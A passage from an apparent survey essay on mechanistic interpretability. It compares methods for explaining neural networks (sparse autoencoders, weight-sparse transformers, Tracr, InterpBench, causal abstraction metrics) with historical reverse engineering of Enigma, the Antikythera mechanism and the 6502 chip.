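Their result shows that some features control the topics they seem to represent. This may not hold for a typical feature, because they discarded features that seemed unlikely to be good for steering and then kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags.

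In defence of autoencoders, Shi and colleagues argue more broadly that poor results at detection or steering don't settle whether a feature is a real part of the network. Similarly, turning a correctly identified gear may be a poor way to move a clock's hands. They conclude that the negative results show the limits of particular tests and uses, but don't show that the whole approach is ineffective.

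The share of the activations that an autoencoder rebuilds is also an unreliable measure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who divided a model's activations for a concept into two components. One, a combination of a few directions chosen for their effect on the words the model would produce, typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation. When they replaced it with the corresponding component of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced everything else. No other group has yet replicated this. If the result is correct, an autoencoder could rebuild 90% of the activations and still miss the part that most affects the model's output, or rebuild far less and keep that part.

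### Training networks that are easier to take apart

A trained network may have no clear parts to find, as Thompson and Layzell suspected of their evolved circuit. Some researchers therefore change the training to produce simpler parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the connections within small language models, much as human designers limit connections in the things they build.

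The researchers trained the models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero, and they gradually reduced how many they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron had only a few connections, so the network could not easily spread one concept over many neurons.

The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it well while every other node stayed fixed at its average activation. A node was a single neuron or a number that a layer read or wrote. The resulting network circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code roughly as well.

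The network circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. An early layer computes two values for each token. One is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes. These 12 nodes can do the task almost perfectly without the rest of the network. Across the tasks, removing the nodes in a network circuit severely damaged performance.

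Another network circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a second detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. The prediction was a demanding test of their explanation because they had not yet seen the model make this error.

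A researcher took about a day to analyse each of the three network circuits by hand, and the team had picked these circuits because they looked simple. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things, though less than in ordinary models.

The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. The team also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and does not expect them ever to match the most capable models.

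They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. During training, they linked the two models with "bridges", which translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The team calls these results preliminary.

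Barez and colleagues describe a compromise that takes less computation, in which researchers further train a finished language model together with a sparse autoencoder. They force the autoencoder's directions to be nearly at right angles to one another, so that each set of activations has only one description in terms of features.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks at even smaller parts, testing whether a person can explain what a single weight does in a weight-sparse model. A person could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models, and the many zeros need no explanation. The same was not true of the ordinary models used for comparison, including Pythia-70m.

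## What the investigators knew beforehand

To explain a weight or a feature, a researcher first has to think of something it could be for. The people who took apart chips, cipher machines and the Antikythera mechanism had the same problem, but they rarely started from nothing. Their prior knowledge fell into five categories: the artifact's purpose, its makers' conventions, a related model, leaked documents and the mathematics of the period. Only some of this knowledge was essential, and some of it was wrong.

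### Which knowledge was indispensable

Nohl and colleagues knew that the Mifare Classic contained a cipher with a 48-bit key, so they knew what to look for on the chip. This mainly saved labour, as they write that they could certainly have reverse engineered the whole chip. Knowing the purpose of the Antikythera mechanism mattered more. Tony Freeth recounts in Scientific American's *An Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculation Machine Reveals New Secrets* that the philologist Albert Rehm found the numbers 19, 76 and 223 on a fragment in 1905–06 and was the first to understand the object as a calculating machine. Price later identified gears with 38 and 127 teeth in the train for the Moon's position. An investigator who knows that the Moon goes round the zodiac 254 times in 19 years can explain both numbers, because 38 is twice 19 and 127, otherwise an awkward prime, is half of 254.

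Rejewski relied on the makers' conventions to guess the order of the wires on Enigma's entry drum. He writes in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma* that the guess was not strictly necessary, because a way to deduce the order was found later, but that the Cipher Bureau was close to abandoning the work when he made it. Dilly Knox's small British team never made this guess, and Welchman writes in *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe* that this stopped the team when it was near success. The habits of a machine's users can also help. When the Germans forbade message keys with three identical letters, operators began to avoid even two, and the Poles could work out the keys from that habit too.

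The related model was the commercial Enigma. Rejewski concluded that buying one had "greatly impeded the task", because its entry drum misled him. That judgment seems too harsh, since his equations also relied on what he had learned from the machine about the rotors and the reflector.

Rejewski called the key lists that the French supplied decisive. His alternative method was laborious, and he doubted that the head of the Cipher Bureau would have paid several people to work on it for so long with no certainty that it would work. *Factoring for the Plugboard* (Lawrence, 2005) estimated that the method would have needed about four years for a reasonable chance of success. But the documents were not enough by themselves. According to Virtual Bletchley Park, the French and the British had the same material and could not break Enigma with it.

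The Poles also had the right mathematics. The theory of permutations was more than a century old, as Rejewski points out, so any cipher bureau could have used it. The Polish bureau thought to train mathematics students who spoke German, and Rejewski later judged the mathematics more useful than the German. Without the theorem about paired cycles, he could not have separated the six permutations.

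To understand the Antikythera mechanism, investigators needed to know its makers' mathematics, and they assumed too much about it. They expected the planets' gears to follow the periods known from Babylonian tablets, but the numbers on the front cover showed that the makers had used better periods for Venus and Saturn.

The codebreakers who worked on Lorenz started with the least information, as they had no machine, related model or leaked documents. Nohl and colleagues still count Lorenz among the ciphers whose investigators began with a rough understanding of the structure. This is fair, because the Bletchley Park codebreakers knew how teleprinters represent letters and took a twelve-letter indicator to mean that the machine had twelve wheels.

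### Advice from a software reverse engineer

In 2022 Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware, described his field's working habits to Neel Nanda, who had studied the modulo 113 network. Nanda published his notes as *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. They record only one expert's experience, but they are unusually specific about guessing.

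A program file can be hundreds of megabytes long, and Yona said trying to reverse engineer all of it is a waste of time. Experts start with strong guesses and collect just enough evidence to choose among them. They run the program on many inputs, form hypotheses about what happens inside, and look for inputs on which the hypotheses would give different results. Beginners tend to follow every variable, while experts skim until they find the part that matters. They can skim because they already know in detail how processors and memory work.

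Recurring patterns, which Yona called motifs, often show investigators where to start. Suppose an investigator wants to find the decompression code in a program that opens images. Decompression needs a lot of floating-point multiplication (multiplying numbers with fractional parts), which the rest of such a program rarely does. If the code that handles input files calls a block, that is only weak evidence that the block does the decompression, but the evidence is strong if the block is also full of floating-point multiplication.

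Yona also tries to think like the programmer. A compiler adds much irrelevant detail, so he thinks in terms of the programming language C rather than individual processor instructions. If there are many ways to produce a behaviour, he asks which one the programmer would have chosen.

Nanda's notes describe a "big disanalogy" between software and neural networks. Software represents its inputs in standard ways, so an investigator knows from the start that an image has a height, a width and pixels in some common format. In a neural network, finding the representations is hard and takes much of the effort. Yona's example of a motif also doesn't apply to neural networks, because nearly everything a network does is floating-point multiplication.

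Nanda suggested building a collection of motifs for neural networks. Researchers would train a small model on a behaviour, work out how the model produces it, and then search a large model for the same pattern, treating a match only as suggestive evidence. He was less sure that they should copy the experts' quick guessing yet, because he thought the field was still learning the basics by analysing networks in detail.

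### The architecture as a programming language

A trained network has no programmer whose choices investigators could imagine, but they know its architecture exactly. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) used that knowledge to turn small transformers into short programs in RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. One operation selects earlier positions in the input and another averages the information there, and together they do what attention does. A third transforms the values at each position separately, as a layer of neurons does.

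The first step, which needs no guessing, turns every route that information can take through the network into a variable in the program. The initial variables are the tokens and their positions, and many later ones are averages of these. This partly avoids the disanalogy in Nanda's notes, because people know what tokens and positions mean. The program behaves exactly like the network if a rescaling step in each layer can be replaced with a simpler, linear one. But its length grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it is too long for anyone to read.

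In the second step, an automatic procedure removes whatever hardly affects the output. It then tries to replace the remaining tables of trained numbers with entries from a library, such as "the same token" or "one position earlier", much as the Mifare team matched gates against a library of shapes. The researchers accepted a program if it gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. They recovered a program that finds the most frequent symbol in a text by counting symbols, and another that checks brackets by counting them.

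The method succeeded mainly on networks that could handle longer inputs than they were trained on, and earlier theory had already suggested that such networks should contain short programs. Huang and colleagues suspect that the networks on which the method failed work in a more tangled way. Those networks might instead contain a simple program that needs operations missing from the library. All the networks were small and used GPT-2's design, whose way of encoding positions most current models have abandoned.

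### Predictions from the data and the objective

Language models arrange the months of the year in a circle in their activations. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived this circle from ordinary text without looking inside a network. They started with word embedding models, simple predecessors of language models that learn a vector for each word only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If one multiplies the vectors of words i and j number by number and adds up the results, the total is approximately

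log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur together and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. The total is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would produce.

For two months, this value depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January is to March roughly as June is to August. Any table of values with that symmetry breaks down into sine and cosine waves, so each month's vector consists of pairs of numbers, a cosine and a sine for one wave per year, another pair for two waves per year, and so on. If the association between months fades exponentially with distance, the size of the nth pair is roughly proportional to

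1/√(1 + (πnσ)²),

where σ measures, in half-years, how slowly the association fades. The first pair is the largest and places the months on a circle. With σ = 1, the second is about half as large and adds a ripple to the circle. Years in history do not repeat, so the theory gives them a rippled curve with two ends instead.

The researchers found these shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. They also removed every sentence that mentioned two months from an embedding model's training text, and the circle remained. Their explanation is that the use of many other words also varies with the season, so the months' positions don't depend only on sentences about months.

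However, they proved these results for word embeddings and only observed the match in language models. The theory also starts from a concept whose order people already know, such as the calendar. It predicts where the months will be, but an investigator still has to find out what the network does with them.

A similar argument starts from the training objective, as in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026). Suppose a hidden source produces the text and switches among three states. To predict the next token as well as possible, a network has to track how probable each state is, given the tokens so far. Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, so researchers can look for that triangle in the activations. But this reasoning describes an ideal predictor. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports tests in which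 language models had to infer such a source from the prompt. The expected shape was visibly weaker in the first 250 tokens, when the models still predicted poorly.

### Saved copies and recurring patterns

Thompson and Layzell learned much about their evolved circuit from its ancestors, and researchers can learn about a neural network in a similar way from checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to compare checkpoints of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Here the crosscoder learns one shared list of features for two or three checkpoints at once, so researchers can see which features exist at each stage. After a billion tokens of training, many of the influential features responded to particular tokens. By 286 billion, features for grammatical categories, such as nouns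 derived from verbs, had replaced them. Features kept changing even after the model's accuracy had levelled off, so researchers looking only at test results would have missed part of the development.

The method works less well when the checkpoints are far apart. More entries in the shared list never become active, and the rebuilt activations raise the model's prediction error by about 0.35, compared with mostly less than 0.2 when the checkpoints are closer together. A feature's history also doesn't reveal its present function, as Saphra's warning about leftovers implies.

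Investigators could compile a catalogue of parts if separately trained networks kept developing the same ones. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list this convergence among the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability. One part that does recur is the induction head, an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. Researchers had described it in language models years before Huang and colleagues recovered it from small networks trained to copy text.

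Other parts are less dependable. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven Pythia models of different sizes for more than 100 features. As model size increased, some features gained a neuron of their own, some split into narrower features, and many others stayed the same or appeared "somewhat randomly". The researchers believed that the kinds of neurons they found exist in all large language models. But the seven models shared a basic design and training text, so their similarities are weak evidence about other model families.

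### Finding the concept one expected

All these substitutes help investigators guess, but a good guess can also lead them to see what they expected. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reverse engineering from starting with a human concept and looking for parts that match it. Starting with the concept carries more of this risk, because a part can match a concept without representing it.

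Gurnee and colleagues explain how this happens with probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a network's activations. Suppose researchers want to find a neuron for politicians. If their examples consist only of people's names, labelled as politicians or not, the probe may pick a neuron that responds to anything political. If they compare politicians' names with random words, it may pick one that responds to any person. In both cases the probe scores well, but the researchers mislabel the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues also define a feature as a property that most people would recognise, which excludes unfamiliar features from the start.

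Researchers may expect a particular shape as well as a particular concept. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes text with a hidden state that had eight values arranged in a ring and could move only to a neighbouring value. The model's average activations for the eight values formed the expected circle. But just after a move, the activations may still reflect the previous value, which is always a neighbour, so averaging could produce a circle even if the model had not arranged the values in a ring. In one check the circle did disappear from the usual plot, which shows the directions of greatest variation. A Fourier analysis still found a plane on which the values lay on a circle in the right order, and the paper concludes that the circle is real. But if eight points are all equally far apart, then for any order there is a plane on which they form a circle in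 that order. The Fourier result therefore needs a comparison, such as with the paper's control text, in which the state could jump to any other value.

The common assumption that features are straight directions can also mislead. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that it is often inadequate because representations can be strongly curved.

A wrong expectation can also make an investigator reject the right answer. According to Freeth's article in Scientific American, Wright dropped the idea that the Antikythera mechanism's pin and slot represented the Moon because the wheel carrying them turned much too fast in his own model of the gearing.

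Even so, researchers have found mechanisms that differ from what a person would expect. Sharkey and colleagues argue that reverse engineering is necessary because AI systems and people often solve problems differently, and they give several examples. Image classifiers have recognised elephants by their skin texture, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A person would add numbers by carrying digits, but the modulo 113 network used waves, and researchers understood its method only in retrospect.

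These cases show that investigators can revise their first expectations, at least when they can test a small network on every input or see which part of a picture matters. The modular addition example is less clear. The waves were a surprise, but Nanda explained them with identities from school trigonometry, which is perhaps the explanation a mathematician would expect. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the network does not combine its two inputs in the way those identities suggest.

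## Trying the methods on systems already understood

Researchers can test a method by using it on a system they already understand. If the method misses the known answer, they have little reason to trust it on a system they don't understand. Biologists and neuroscientists proposed such tests years before anyone built them for neural networks.

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist who studied cell death, imagined biologists trying their methods on a radio. An engineer who wants to understand a radio traces its components and draws a circuit diagram. Lazebnik suggested that biologists would obtain many identical radios, shoot metal particles at them from close range and record which damaged component went with which fault. When Brown retells the story in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), they end up with a neat diagram in which the antenna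 feeds the circuit board and the board feeds the speaker, but nobody could build a radio from it.

Brown then imagines neuroscientists investigating a computer. One of them measures the heat from each component and finds that the processor is active during almost every task. Another collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that all those with display problems have damaged video cards. Both findings are correct, but neither explains how the computer works.

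### Three games on a simulated processor

These were thought experiments, but Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a real experiment on the 6502, using the netlist that the Visual6502 group had recovered from photographs of the chip. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on a simulation, treated the games as three behaviours of an animal, and analysed the chip as they had learned to analyse brains. The simulation gave them the state of every transistor and wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second of activity.

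They also knew what a satisfying answer would look like. A processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other units on or off. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the signals connect the registers that hold them to the arithmetic unit, which adds them. The result goes into a register or back to memory, and the cycle repeats with the next instruction.

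Each unit can be explained in the same way, in terms of its own parts. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for eight-bit numbers, which is made of adders for single bits. Those are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Most of this explanation can be given without mentioning individual transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether any of their methods would lead an investigator towards this explanation.

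### The Donkey Kong transistor

For the ablation experiment, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on, started each game, and checked whether the processor drew the first frame.

| Result of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the 3,510 transistors in the netlist.)

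None of the 186 transistors was designed for Donkey Kong, because the processor dates from 1975 and the game from 1981. They belong to adders and other simple units that any program can use, but an investigator who knew nothing about processors might conclude that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors. Suppose Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction before its first frame and the other two games don't. Disabling a transistor that matters only for that instruction would stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two running, but it would also stop any other game that used the instruction so early. The result therefore depends on which games the investigator happened to choose.

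The 1,565 transistors whose loss had no effect are also easy to misinterpret. Some may matter only later in a game than the test ran, or for instructions that none of the three games had used by that point. Others may normally be on at the moments that matter, so forcing them on changes nothing.

### Wiring and activity

Jonas and Kording also looked for structure in the wiring. They used an algorithm they had developed for nerve cells to sort the transistors around three registers into types by their connections. The types made some sense. One contained transistors that store data in time with the clock, and another contained those that connect the registers to a shared set of wires. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting didn't show how the registers contribute to running a program.

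Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which shows how strongly it responds to different stimuli. Jonas and Kording drew one for each transistor by plotting how often it had recently switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors switched on much more often at particular brightnesses. Jonas and Kording picked out five of these, knowing from the chip's design that none of them directly controls brightness. The pattern probably appears because both the picture and the processor's work change from one stage of a game to the next. A neuron in a language model could seem tuned to a topic for a similarly indirect reason.

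Correlations between transistors were no more informative. Among 64 transistors, most pairs seemed almost independent, but a model that treated all 64 as independent predicted their combined activity very badly. Neuroscientists had found the same pattern in real neurons and often took it as a clue to how neurons interact. But the transistors produced it too, even though they interact in a much simpler way, so the pattern is weak evidence about how neurons interact.

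Another method, Granger causality, tests whether the past activity of one region helps predict the activity of another, beyond what the second region's own past predicts. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. Someone without the design could not have told the correct links from the wrong ones.

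The last method, dimensionality reduction, described the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of six patterns. Jonas and Kording chose six because that number gave the most interpretable results. They compared the patterns with 25 signals they knew from the chip's design. Two patterns followed the two phases of the clock, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

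These signals are real and important, and this was probably the most successful of the methods. But knowing that a processor has a clock and uses memory is still a long way from knowing how it carries out an instruction. Like the features of a sparse autoencoder, the patterns also came without names, and Jonas and Kording could name these three because they had a list of candidates.

### Were the tests fair?

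Running a whole game involves many different computations, so it is a poor experiment. Jonas and Kording agree that the ablations could have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation, and that it would have helped to control exactly which code was running. But they argue that neuroscientists have the same problem, because it is extremely difficult to make an animal do something that requires only one kind of computation.

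That is a good reply for brains, but it works less well for neural networks. Researchers can give a network any input and change a single word, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Dallas with Oakland. The experiment is therefore a stronger warning about running a network on a mass of ordinary text and looking for patterns than about making carefully chosen comparisons.

Designing better inputs also requires a hypothesis, because an investigator has to suspect that there is an adder before designing a test for one. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Klix and colleagues knew that chips contain adders, and started with them on the iPhone chip. Michael Steil's work with the 6502 netlist had shown that it contained the answer, but he had knowledge of processors that the neuroscience methods didn't use.

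Another objection is that a processor is not much like a brain. Jonas and Kording accept that brains are analogue, far more parallel, and evolved rather than designed by a small team, as the 6502 was. But they argue that many of the differences should make the processor easier to understand. It has a few thousand parts of one type and behaves the same way every time, and an investigator can observe and change everything in the simulation. They ask why anyone should expect methods that fail on such a simple system to succeed on a brain.

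Brains and processors respond differently to damage, which may weaken comparisons between them. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an experiment in which Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in zebrafish larvae. The larvae's swimming often changed only subtly, and they swam more often after damage to one area thought to be important for swimming. A damaged processor is more likely to crash or carry on as before. Benster therefore suggests that investigators may learn more about a brain by mapping which areas are active during a task than by damaging it. He also doubts that a lesion experiment of this kind would explain a processor.

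Benster also points out that Jonas and Kording never stimulated groups of parts directly. An investigator could vary the voltages on one transistor until its behaviour was clear, then do the same with a few transistors to discover the logic gates, and then with an adder. Combined with the wiring diagram, the results might reveal the full hierarchy. The plan is plausible for a chip, but it assumes that the system has modules and the investigator can find their boundaries. Benster says nobody knows whether this assumption holds for the brain, and whether it holds for trained networks is also the main uncertainty about them.

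### Compiling a program into a network

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many methods for studying neural networks closely resemble methods for studying brains. For example, a linear probe is essentially the same as multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established way to interpret brain activity. It therefore makes sense to test network methods on a known system too. But researchers don't know the algorithm inside a typical trained network, so they have had to build networks around algorithms they chose themselves.

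Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns programs in the RASP language into transformer weights. It first lists the program's variables and the values each can take. It then translates each operation into a transformer component, using a library of hand-made parts. Finally, it arranges the components in layers and reserves a separate part of the residual stream for each variable. Huang and colleagues later worked in the opposite direction, from trained networks to RASP programs.

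One of the programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, a layer of neurons marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks up to the current token. The residual stream has 14 numbers per token, of which 12 describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction.

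A researcher can apply a method to a network compiled from a known program and compare the result with the program. Lindner and colleagues liken the usual situation in interpretability to inventing a microscope lens without pointing it at a familiar shape. But compiled networks are unrealistically tidy. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no superposition because each variable is stored separately.

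### InterpBench

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make such networks more realistic by training them, while still controlling which algorithm they learned. Their collection has 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs, and GPT-4 wrote 26 of those programs. The other transformer completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, using a simplified version of a network circuit that other researchers had proposed for GPT-2.

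The training relies on interchange interventions, which run a network on one input but replace some of its activations with those from another. Suppose a network should implement the program that counts the letter x. The researchers choose a component to hold the marks, then run the network on "aaaa" with that component's activations copied from "xxxx". With the same swap, the program would output 1 at every position, so training pushes the network to do the same.

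This is not enough, because other components may also learn to influence the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second requirement that replacing the activations of any component outside the chosen ones must leave the output unchanged. They trained their 16 main networks until all of them met both requirements on every test example.

They then used these 16 networks to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. Each method ranked a network's connections by how likely they were to belong to the circuit, and its score was the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

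| Method | Result compared with ACDC |
|---|---|
| ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them | – |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | No significant difference |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | Significantly worse |
| Subnetwork probing on components | Significantly worse (p ≈ 0.0004) |
| Ordinary attribution patching | Significantly worse |

All of these methods except ACDC use gradients, as training does. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score for subnetwork probing on components about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which used mostly network circuits that people had found by hand, showed no clear difference between the two methods. The new result is more reliable in one respect, because a circuit found by hand may be wrong or incomplete.

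### From planted algorithms to learned ones

Researchers mainly want to understand networks in which nobody has planted an algorithm. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement, not as proof that a method works.

In one experiment, even a little training changed how a compiled network represented part of its algorithm. The experiment used gradient descent to squeeze compiled networks into a smaller residual stream, and penalised any departure from the original activations. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but its activations had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 would be a match. The program had used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single number.

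Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that their InterpBench networks are a better guide than Tracr networks. The InterpBench weights are distributed similarly to those of ordinarily trained networks. On 11 tasks, the researchers also used ACDC to remove the parts of a network it classified as irrelevant, then measured the accuracy of what remained. The results for ordinarily trained networks correlated more strongly with those for InterpBench networks than with those for Tracr networks. This suggests ACDC behaves similarly on planted and learned algorithms, but it doesn't show that ACDC gives correct answers on the learned ones, because nobody knows the correct answers.

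The ranking of methods may not carry over either. The gradients in InterpBench networks were very small, possibly because the researchers trained the networks to perfection, and that may be why ordinary attribution patching and subnetwork probing did badly. If so, the same methods might do better on an ordinary network, which would weaken Gupta and colleagues' argument that a method that fails on such simple networks won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models.

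The networks are also very small, and each performs only one task, so the team didn't use them to test sparse autoencoders. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds some variety by building different algorithms for the same task into networks with two to six layers. Researchers can then check whether a method can tell the algorithms apart, which was the difficulty with the Clock and the Pizza.

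Every planted algorithm is still one that a person or GPT-4 could write as a short program. A method that finds tidy parts well will do well on such tests, whether or not trained networks have tidy parts. A direct test would need a trained network whose algorithm researchers knew for certain. The modulo 113 network looked like a good candidate until other researchers questioned how it combines its two inputs.

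### Ten simulated systems

Other benchmarks don't compare results with a known mechanism. SAEBench (2025) scores sparse autoencoders on properties such as how accurately they reconstruct activations. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues object that a method can score well on such properties and still recover the wrong mechanism.

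One study tested whether more than thirty measures used to judge explanations could distinguish valid explanations from invalid ones. For each of ten simulated systems, the researchers wrote a correct explanation and set up situations in which it no longer fitted. The systems included a gas, a population of predators and prey, a neural network compiled with Tracr to sort, and the 6502 microprocessor.

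Measures that only compare outputs did badly on the harder cases, because a wrong explanation can still give the right outputs. For example, suppose a system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while a wrong explanation has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3 for every input. But if m is set to 6 by hand, the system outputs 9 and the explanation predicts 7.

The measure that Méloux and colleagues propose, the causal abstraction error, is the average of

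D(E(ν), τ(M(μ)))

over many interventions. Here μ is a change to the system M, and ν is the corresponding change to the explanation E. The function τ translates the system's response into the terms of the explanation, and D is the disagreement between the two. Some of the interventions also disturb parts of the system that the explanation leaves out.

Another example shows why those disturbances are useful. According to the explanation, x determines m, m determines y, and two other values, a and b, have no effect. In the faulty case, y is actually "m OR (a XOR b)". As long as a and b are equal, the second term is 0 and the explanation predicts y correctly. Changing only a then makes y equal to 1, whatever m is.

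In six small examples of this kind, only the new measure detected every fault. A version of it that didn't disturb the omitted parts missed two. Interchange intervention accuracy, the standard score for interchange interventions, detected only two. InterpBench certifies its networks with this score, which checks only the output. Its second requirement covers the omitted components but also checks only the output, so the planted algorithms may not be exactly what the networks compute. Gupta and colleagues found a hint of this themselves when they set components outside the planted circuits to zero and the outputs sometimes changed, although many researchers consider that kind of ablation unreliable.

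For most systems, 30 interventions were enough to detect an invalid explanation almost every time. But if an explanation is wrong for only a small fraction p of inputs, the number of tests needed is roughly proportional to 1/p. In the Tracr networks, the size of the network hardly affected this number. If an explanation of a language model were wrong for one text in a million, it could therefore pass a very long series of tests.

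The results favour the measure, but its inventors designed the examples they tested it on, and they suggest blind evaluations. In most of the ten systems the explanation covered every relevant part, so the evidence in favour of disturbing the parts an explanation omits comes mainly from the small examples.

For the 6502, Méloux and colleagues compared simulations at the level of transistors, gates and instructions, and tested whether their measure could detect an accumulator whose highest bit was stuck at 0. They checked only the registers and status flags after single instructions. The measure could detect the fault because someone had already supplied an explanation in terms of registers, which is what Jonas and Kording had hoped their methods would help to find. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure judges explanations but doesn't find them, and that a sufficiently contrived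 translation between system and explanation could still pass.

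## How to tell whether a reconstruction is right

A check is useful to the extent that a wrong reconstruction would fail it. The people who reconstructed ciphers, chips and gear trains all had checks, but some were much easier to pass by accident than others.

### Messages, games and gears

Reading new messages was the strongest of the historical checks, because decrypting a message with almost any wrong account of a cipher machine produces gibberish. With six plugboard cords, Enigma had about 10¹⁶ daily settings (105,456 for the rotors times about 100 billion for the plugboard). Someone with the wrong wiring could try them all on a 100-letter message. Even if ten of the 26 letters could continue a readable text at every point, which is generous, the chance that 100 random letters are readable would be (10/26)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴¹. So it is practically impossible that any setting would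 produce German by accident.

This argument works only if the wiring stays the same from message to message, as it did in the Poles' reconstruction. There are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ ways to wire three rotors, so someone who invented new wiring for each message might well find some that made that message readable.

Readable messages say nothing about details that never affect them, such as the designers' reasons for choosing a particular wiring.

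Running old games on a simulated chip is also a demanding check, but it only tests the parts that the games use. In Jonas and Kording's ablations of the 6502, all three of their games still reached the first frame with any one of 1,565 transistors, nearly half the chip, stuck on. If the Visual6502 group had made a single tracing error with the same effect as one of these faults, starting those games would not have revealed it, though playing them for longer might have.

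A gear train that matches an astronomical period is much weaker evidence for a reconstruction if the investigators used that period to choose the gears. The same problem affects a working replica of an incomplete device. The Poles could test their copy of Enigma on messages that the Germans had enciphered on the original, but the Antikythera mechanism will never produce new output. Researchers can only compare a replica of it with the sky and with fragments they already used to design it, and rival models pass that test. A working replica therefore shows only that such a machine was possible. A replica that jams may be more informative, because it counts against a particular design.

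### Predicting what a network will do

Researchers can run a neural network whenever they like, so they can test an explanation on new inputs. Gao and colleagues tested theirs by predicting that a very long list would make their model close too few brackets.

One such prediction is much weaker evidence than one readable message, because it tests a single choice, one bracket or two, while a message tests a hundred letters at once. Researchers can make up for this by running many varied tests. But output tests cannot distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same output, so researchers also need to intervene inside the network.

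### Ablation and parts that compensate for one another

Barez and colleagues call a network circuit necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour. They call it sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers replace all activations outside the circuit with those from an input that lacks the relevant information. Researchers often treat a circuit that passes both tests as a faithful explanation.

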